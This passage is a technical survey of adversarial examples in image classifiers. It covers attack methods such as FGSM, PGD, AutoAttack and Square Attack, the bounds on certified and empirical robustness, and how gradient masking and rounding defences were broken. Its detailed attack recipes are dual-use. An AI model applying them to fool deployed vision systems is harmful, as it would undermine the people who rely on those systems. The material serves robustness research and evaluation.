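# Limits of adversarial training and curvature regularisers for neural network robustness

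## Nearby inputs that change a network's answer

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network classifies wrongly, even though it lies within a stated distance of one the network classifies correctly. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network, GoogLeNet, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho, *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024). The two images look the same to the human eye.

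Twelve years of research have not solved the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes using publicly available models to perturb images so that they mislead commercial AI systems whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. Most of the research is on image classifiers, partly because the effect is easy to show with pictures.

### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

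The simplest way to get a score is a weighted sum. In a lecture at the University of Michigan, Johnson (2022) uses an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. The weights for cat are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 = −97.9, plus a constant. A deep network stacks many layers of these sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. The most common step, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

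Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat scores of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum turns the scores into probabilities, and cat gets 0.84. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, here 0.17. Now suppose a slight change to the pixels shifts the scores to 1.5, 1.8 and 0. The probability of cat falls to 0.39, the loss rises to 0.95, and the network answers dog.

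The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is 3 − 1 = 2 for the first picture and 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 for the second, so it passes through zero somewhere between them. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs where the margin is zero.

A larger margin usually means a lower loss, but not always. If the first of three classes is correct, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a correct answer with a loss of 0.92, while 0.48, 0.52 and 0 give a wrong answer with a loss of only 0.73. Searching for inputs that increase the loss is therefore slightly different from searching for inputs that the network misclassifies.

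### How near is near

Norms measure the distance between two images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists a third commonly used norm, ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changed.

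Given a norm and a distance limit ε, the ball around an image $x_0$ is the set of all inputs within that limit. For ℓ∞,

$$B = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight steps. A red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can also change by up to eight steps at the same time.

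The choice of norm changes which images count as near. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by 127 steps of 1/255, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, but it allows only about two steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of networks built to resist attack, uses both limits, which it took from earlier work. The limits are meant to ensure that every image in the ball keeps its true class, but this is a judgement about the images that the mathematics does not guarantee.

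### Slope and bend

To find a harmful change, it helps to know which way the loss rises. Take a toy image with two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, whose loss near zero is

$$L(a,b) = 0.2 + 2a - b + 10a^2.$$

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each pixel value: $2 + 20a$ for $a$, and −1 for $b$. At $a = b = 0$ it is (2, −1), so the loss rises when $a$ goes up or $b$ goes down. If neither value may move by more than 0.1, the gradient predicts that the loss will be highest at $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.1$, where it will be 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The actual loss there is 0.6. With a limit of 0.3, the predicted loss is 1.1 and the actual loss is 2.0. The error grows with distance because the prediction is based on the slopes at the starting point, but the slope for $a$ increases as $a$ does.

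The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how the loss curves. Each entry is the rate at which one slope changes as one pixel value changes. In the toy image, the entry for $a$ with itself is 20, so the slope in $a$ doubles from 2 to 4 between $a = 0$ and $a = 0.1$. The other three entries are zero. The eigenvalues of the matrix give the curvature along its principal directions. Here they are 20 and 0, so the loss curves along $a$ and is linear along $b$. A loss has good local linearity in a ball if its value and gradient at the centre predict it well everywhere inside.

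All these derivatives are with respect to the input, not the weights as in training. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient has 3,072 entries and the input Hessian about 9.4 million. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) avoid writing out the whole matrix by comparing gradients at two points a short distance apart. They also measure curvature this way because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero at almost every point, even where the gradient changes a great deal across the ball. Curvature in this field therefore usually means change in the gradient over a finite distance.

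### What a failed attack leaves open

Researchers want to know a network's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the ball contains no adversarial example. One adversarial example is enough to show that an image doesn't count towards this share, and anyone can check the example by running the network once and measuring the distance. Proving that none exists is harder because it requires ruling out the whole ball. Even if only 8-bit images count, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels at ε = 8/255, so the ball can contain roughly $10^{3780}$ images.

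An attack, in this literature, is a procedure that searches the ball for a misclassified input. When it succeeds, it has proved that an error exists. When it fails, the ball may be clean or the search may have been poor, and the failure alone gives no way to tell. Only a certificate, a proof that covers every point in the ball, establishes absence. Applied to a whole test set, this gives

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

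Croce and colleagues note that computing the middle term exactly is intractable in general, so published figures are nearly always one of the outer two. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that the certified figure holds against any adversary who stays within the norm limit, while accuracy under a fixed set of attacks holds only against those attacks.

The upper bound can be very loose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used several methods to attack an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under an attack that takes a single gradient step, but only 0.2% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps inside the ball. The single-step attack alone would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

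The lower bound can be just as uninformative. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) measured both bounds on networks of one architecture. Some were trained adversarially, meaning on adversarial examples that PGD finds during training. Others were trained with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove afterwards, such as SABR.

| Distance limit (ℓ∞, CIFAR-10) | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Certified (lower bound) | Under attack (upper bound) |
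|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial, with PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial, with PGD | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |

At 8/255, the two networks have almost the same accuracy under attack. The SABR network's true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, while the adversarially trained network's could be anything up to 35.93%. The "about 0%" is a weak finding because the verification program ran out of time, at 1,000 seconds per image, on each of the first ten images, and Mao and colleagues extrapolated from those ten. Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack shows whether an adversarial example exists. The SABR network's narrower range comes with 26 percentage points less accuracy on clean images.

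The best results in the field show the same gap. In *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel (2026) found on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. The second figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. The highest certified accuracy at that limit in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues is 35.41%, for a different and much smaller network. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the leading certified training methods and concluded that progress at the larger limits has stalled.

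### Pockets or straight lines

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues altered spam e-mails so that linear filters let them through. Deep networks surprised people because such small changes could fool them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this exactly, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation algorithm. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. In one set of examples, the network classifies altered photographs of various subjects as ostriches. They named these inputs "adversarial examples".

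Small changes chosen by the search did more damage than much larger random ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The search reduced accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, spread densely through the input space much as the rational numbers are among the reals. Random sampling would then almost never find one, even though one lies close to nearly every image.

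The same paper already contains the reasoning behind certificates. It computes a bound on how far each layer can stretch a change in its input, and the product of these bounds limits how far the whole network can stretch one. A small product would rule out adversarial examples, but the paper notes that a large one does not show that they exist. For AlexNet, the image network it tests, the bounds for the eight weight layers multiply to nearly 800,000.

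They also trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST data, made adversarial examples for the first, and enlarged the changes to 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This result fits the idea of pockets badly, because the idea doesn't explain why two networks would have pockets in the same places.

Goodfellow and colleagues answered that there are no pockets. In their view networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and their argument starts from a single weighted sum. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input $x$ gives

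$$w^\top(x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

If every entry of $\eta$ has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, the weighted sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of the weights. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to $n$. With ε = 8/255 and $m$ = 0.01, the sum shifts by about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and by about 47 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift for the CIFAR-10 image is then only about 0.02, which is why random noise has so little effect.

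Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because designers choose components, such as the ReLU, that behave almost linearly and so make training easier. If so, one step along the signs of the gradient should be enough to cause an error, and it often was. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, such a step made one kind of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The hypothesis also offers an explanation for shared errors, since networks that learn similar weights will be vulnerable in similar directions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that the hypothesis explains every error.

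The gap between 38.0% and 0.2% is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If the loss were linear across the ball, a single step along the signs of the gradient would reach its highest point, and further steps would add almost nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that a more nearly linear loss makes a network more robust. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "too linear" conflates how steep a function is with how straight it is. A small change to the input can raise a straight loss a lot if the slope is steep, but only a little if the slope is gentle and the loss stays straight over that distance.

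Whether gradient-based searches can always find an adversarial example when one exists therefore depends on the shape of the loss inside the ball of radius ε, which ordinary training does not control. One can try to control it through adversarial training or by penalising curvature directly, as CURE does. This raises the question of what such training guarantees about errors that no attack has found. Both questions take ε as given, but researchers have not agreed on the distance at which a wrong answer stops being a robustness failure and becomes an ordinary mistake about a different picture. Why they have not agreed is a separate question.

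## How gradient search finds adversarial examples

### One step on a linear classifier

On a linear classifier, gradient search needs only one step and never misses. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a single weighted sum, so that its margin at an image $x$ is $m(x) = w^\top x + b$. As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the most damaging ℓ∞ change moves every pixel value by the full ε, here against the sign of its weight $w_i$. The lowest margin anywhere in the ball is therefore

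$$m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The answer can flip only if ε times the sum of the absolute weights exceeds the margin.

Take a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.9 and 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so ε must exceed 0.9/30.72, which is about 0.029, or 7.5/255. At a limit of 8/255, the step produces an adversarial example. At 7/255 it fails, and here the failure proves that the ball contains none. (Pixel values near 0 or 1 may have less room to move, which can only raise the threshold.)

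Under the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging change points along the weight vector, not along its signs. It lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 0.55 here, so ε must be about 1.62 to bring the margin to zero. The classifier is therefore provably safe on this image at the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, even though it fails at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

With ten classes, each of the nine wrong classes has its own weighted sum, and so its own best direction for raising that sum above the correct class's. An exact search tries all nine directions.

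### From one step to many

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient of the loss in place of the weights and moved every pixel value by the full limit:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. On a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

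When the loss curves, the step can overshoot the point of highest loss. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value as $L(a) = 1 + 4a - 20a^2$, the search starts at $a = 0$, and the pixel value can change by at most 0.3. The slope at the start is 4, so FGSM moves the full distance to $a = 0.3$. This step passes the highest loss, 1.2 at $a = 0.1$, and lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.4.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for the ℓ∞ ball $B$, each step takes the current image $u_t$ to

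$$u_{t+1} = \Pi_B\big(u_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(u_t))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and $\Pi_B$ is the projection, which returns the image to the ball. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each value. If a red value of 120 can change by at most 8 and a step takes it to 130, the projection sets it to 128. It also keeps every rescaled value between 0 and 1. For ℓ2, the step usually follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

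The success of gradient search depends heavily on its step size. In the one-pixel example, a search with steps of 0.04 climbs to 0.12 and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12, with a loss of 1.19, close to the maximum. With steps of 0.6, it bounces between the two ends of the allowed range, 0.3 and −0.3, and never comes near the peak. With very small steps, it runs out of iterations before it has moved far. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 to train their CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8/255. Those steps total 14/255, which is more than enough to reach any side of the ball from its centre.

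PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, because following the gradient from the original image may lead to a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in the ball. Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and the attack succeeds if any run finds an adversarial example. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

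### What the search should climb

PGD can climb any function of the scores, and a poor choice can make it useless. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability, and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$-(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

If the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when confidence is high enough, the gradient rounds to exactly zero. The search then has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is close by.

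A network can reach this state without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its scores by 100 doesn't change its answers or decision boundaries. But scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 300, 100 and 0, and the probability of the second class drops to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small to store in the usual 32-bit format.

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, avoids the probabilities. It is simply minus the margin:

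$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so climbing it means heading for an error, which is not always true of cross-entropy. The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores, however, and an extreme scale could in principle disable it too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore divided it by another difference between scores. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

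$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Adding a constant to all the scores (also called logits), or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the DLR loss unchanged.

| Scores (first class correct) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 300, 100, 0 | about 0 | −200 | −0.67 |
| 1.5, 1.8, 0 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

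Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. When their attack maximised cross-entropy, the network's accuracy fell only to 79.67%. With the DLR loss and five restarts, it fell to 44.50%. Ordinary PGD on cross-entropy was ineffective against the same network because nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

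The margin and DLR losses also have targeted versions, which replace the highest wrong score with the score of one chosen wrong class. Running the attack on a deep network once per wrong class corresponds to trying all nine directions on a linear classifier. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, nine targeted runs lowered accuracy under the DLR loss from 46.03% to 44.28%.

### Auto-PGD and the other members of AutoAttack

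Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ball, so the search ranges widely at first. Each update carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

The algorithm checks at fixed points whether to halve its step size. With 100 iterations, these checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. In the one-pixel example, bouncing between the ends with a step of 0.6 would trigger a halving, and smaller steps would eventually settle near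 the peak.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The average gains were modest. With cross-entropy, for example, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the loss made more difference, as Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR.

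AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first runs Auto-PGD once on cross-entropy, the second runs it nine times on the targeted DLR loss, and the other two are of a different kind. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. In tests on published defences, it nearly always found lower accuracy than their developers had reported.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced one of the additions, FAB. This attack searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed distance. FAB uses the gradients of the scores to approximate the decision boundary by a flat surface, and repeats this as the image changes. For a linear classifier the boundary is flat, and the smallest ℓ∞ change is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which was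 7.5/255 in the earlier example. Because FAB returns a distance, one run gives a robustness estimate for every ε. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes.

The fourth member, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses random search, which needs the network's scores but no gradients. For ℓ∞, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by ε. It then changes one randomly placed square at a time, using smaller squares as the search goes on. It sets each colour channel inside the square to its original value plus or minus ε, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Almost every value therefore stays at one of its two extremes, where Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie.

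Square Attack isn't guaranteed to find an adversarial example. For a smooth loss with no distance limit, Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a variant of random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may be a poor local optimum. The method is useful because it fails for different reasons than PGD does, and a zero gradient doesn't stop it. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 queries per image.

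### Does PGD stand in for every gradient attack?

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained against PGD. The final losses for each image and network fell in a narrow range, with no outliers.

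The searches ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped between these end points, so the ball contained many separate local maxima of almost equal height. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing power, not against every conceivable adversary.

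They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. The experiment limits only the share of starting points that lead to such maxima. If 3 in 100,000 starting points led to one, all 100,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of missing it. The runs could easily miss a smaller region, and in 3,072 dimensions an adversarial example may well be in one. A narrow range of losses also doesn't always settle whether an adversarial example exists, because a small difference in loss can separate a right answer from a wrong one.

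Their own results show that measured robustness depends on how much the attack searches. Their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one start, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. These results don't refute the conjecture, since all of the attacks are PGD, but they show that robustness to one run of PGD doesn't establish robustness to PGD with more steps or restarts.

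Later attacks test the conjecture better. The CIFAR-10 network had a reported accuracy of 47.04% under PGD. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, also a first-order attack, lowered this to 44.75%, and the full AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. The conjecture was roughly right for this network, since several years of better attacks reduced accuracy by about three more percentage points. Square Attack was much weaker and left accuracy at 53.10%.

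On the MNIST network the order reversed. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57% with either loss. Mądry and colleagues had expected an attacker without gradient access to be weaker. The result shows that even a network trained against PGD can have adversarial examples that gradient searches miss and random search finds. It doesn't refute their conjecture, which was only about first-order attacks.

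The conjecture does not hold for all networks. The network whose accuracy fell from 79.67% to 44.50% when the attack used a different loss is a counterexample, because both attacks were first-order. PGD on cross-entropy is a good substitute for other gradient attacks on some networks, notably those trained against it, but a very poor one on others.

### When a gradient step provably works

Several theorems identify networks on which a gradient step finds an adversarial example with high probability. These networks choose between two classes by the sign of a single output $f(x)$. The theorems use ℓ2 distance, and the step follows the gradient of $f$ itself.

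An argument similar to the one for linear classifiers works for any function whose gradient changes little compared with its length. Suppose $f(x)$ is positive and at most $A$, its gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ anywhere within a distance of $2A/C$. Then $f$ falls at a rate of at least $2C/3$ along a straight step against the gradient at $x$. After a distance of $2A/C$, it has fallen by at least $4A/3$, which is more than $A$, so its sign has flipped.

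Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that these conditions hold for most two-layer networks with random weights. For inputs with $d$ values and length $\sqrt{d}$, the output and the length of the gradient are both of constant size with high probability. If the activation function is smooth, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. A step of constant length therefore barely changes the gradient, but it is enough to flip the answer. The step's length relative to the input's is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 1.8% times a constant.

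For smooth networks, the proof requires the number of neurons to grow more slowly than exponentially in the number of inputs $d$. The Hessian doesn't help for ReLU networks, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly. That proof requires somewhat more neurons than inputs, at least of order $d\log^2 d$, and far fewer than $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The constant in the step size grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that some limit on depth is unavoidable, because a random ReLU network can be so deep that its output is almost constant, so a step cannot reach a different answer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in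 Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then removed the upper limit on width and allowed a broad class of activation functions. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

These networks are all fully connected, whereas image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof gives no way to find them. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95, again at a relative distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ for typical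 inputs. Their proof requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but they conjecture that the result holds for it too.

These theorems show that a gradient step of a certain length finds an adversarial example in networks that are fragile at that distance. They do not show that gradient search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, which would also have to hold at shorter distances and in networks where adversarial examples are rare. The theorems also assume random weights, so they describe networks before training.

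In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained in the "lazy" regime. In this regime, which is common in theoretical work, a very wide network fits its data while each neuron's weights barely move from their random starting values. They proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks of suitable width, one gradient step on the input still flips the answer with high probability. The result holds for every network close enough to the starting weights, whatever the training method, so adversarial training does not help if the weights stay in that region. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further away.

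Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, dropped the requirement that the weights stay near their starting values. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in $k$ well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. If training gets the loss low enough, it moves towards networks that classify new data well but can be fooled by changing the input by a length of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. The same change works on nearly all inputs of a class, and its reverse works on the other class. This change points along a fixed combination of the cluster centres, so anyone who knows the centres can compute it without the network's gradient. The theorem doesn't establish that a gradient step on the input would find it.

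For the same data, Frei and colleagues also constructed a network that resists input changes of length up to $\sqrt{d}/8$. With many clusters, that is much longer than the change that fools the trained networks. The fragility therefore comes from the solution training tends to find, not from the data.

Only experiments can show whether practical trained networks are nearly linear in the sense the theorems require. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided lines through the input space into the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. The paper reports significantly more pieces along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. The count alone does not justify that conclusion, because a function can have many pieces with almost the same slope. The random ReLU networks of Bartlett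 and colleagues, for example, are nearly linear despite their many kinks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide stronger evidence against near-linearity, a large gap between the results of one-step and twenty-step gradient attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network.

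## Why gradient search can miss an adversarial example that exists

### A bump on a flat surface

Gradient search cannot always find an adversarial example, and a small construction proves it. Take a CIFAR-10 image $x_0$ with no pixel value close to 0 or 1, and a network with two classes. The score of the correct class is 1 for every input. The score of the wrong class is

$$z_{\text{wrong}}(x) = 255 \cdot \operatorname{ReLU}\big(r - \|x - c\|_\infty\big), \qquad r = 4/255.$$

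This score is zero everywhere except within 4/255 of the point $c$, where it forms a bump that reaches 4 at the centre. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, since $|t| = \operatorname{ReLU}(t) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-t)$ and $\max(s,t) = s + \operatorname{ReLU}(t - s)$. The network predicts the wrong class at every point within 3/255 of $c$.

We place the bump at a point $c$, which we get by moving each of the 3,072 values of $x_0$ up or down by 6/255, according to a coin toss. This point lies inside the ball of radius 8/255 and the network misclassifies it, so it is an adversarial example. The original image lies outside the bump.

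Outside the bump both scores are constant, so the gradient of any loss computed from them is exactly zero. FGSM and PGD never leave $x_0$. A random start helps only if it lands in the bump. The bump is a cube with sides of length $2r$ and the ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, so the probability of that is at most

$$(r/\varepsilon)^d = (1/2)^{3072} \approx 10^{-925}.$$

Because the margin is flat here, taking more steps or changing the step size or the loss makes no difference. Square Attack uses no gradients, but it fails too, because it keeps a change only if the margin falls. Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 random starts would have given the same loss every time.

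Training can also hide adversarial examples from gradient search on a small scale. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) trained 26 small networks to hide adversarial examples at 260 points chosen in advance. One part of the training loss pushed the network to misclassify each chosen point, but stopped pushing once the wrong class was ahead by 0.01. The other part was adversarial training against PGD with up to 150 restarts, which removed errors that PGD could find. The researchers then discarded every planted example that AutoAttack, or PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, could find, which left 206.

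In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, the hidden examples were very close to the decision boundary. Changes averaging 0.00026 in one network and 0.00073 in the other restored the right answer, while the distance limits were 0.5 and 0.2. The inputs were random data with at most 75 values, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training hides errors this well. Zhou and colleagues designed it to catch verification programs that wrongly report a proof, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list it among the competition's benchmarks.

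### Rounding, randomness and depth

A network masks its gradients when following them does not lead to adversarial examples that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for masking in nine defences from a single conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Most of the masking came from components the developers had added.

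Rounding is the simplest component that can hide an adversarial example from gradient search. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/7 before classifying the image. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded image, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. But a change of 8/255 can raise a pixel value from 0.20 to 0.23, which moves the rounded value from 0.14 to 0.29.

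Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack keeps the rounding when it computes the network's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the search, because the rounded image stays close to the original.

A more recent case is Sabre, a defence that processes images before classifying them and was accepted at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of its code. The third version rounded its inputs to eight levels, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini switched off the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, robust accuracy was 0%. The second version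 used a supposedly smooth rounding function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so gradient steps led away from the adversarial examples. The first version's evaluation code applied BPDA to a component that already had a useful gradient, which replaced that gradient with a worse one.

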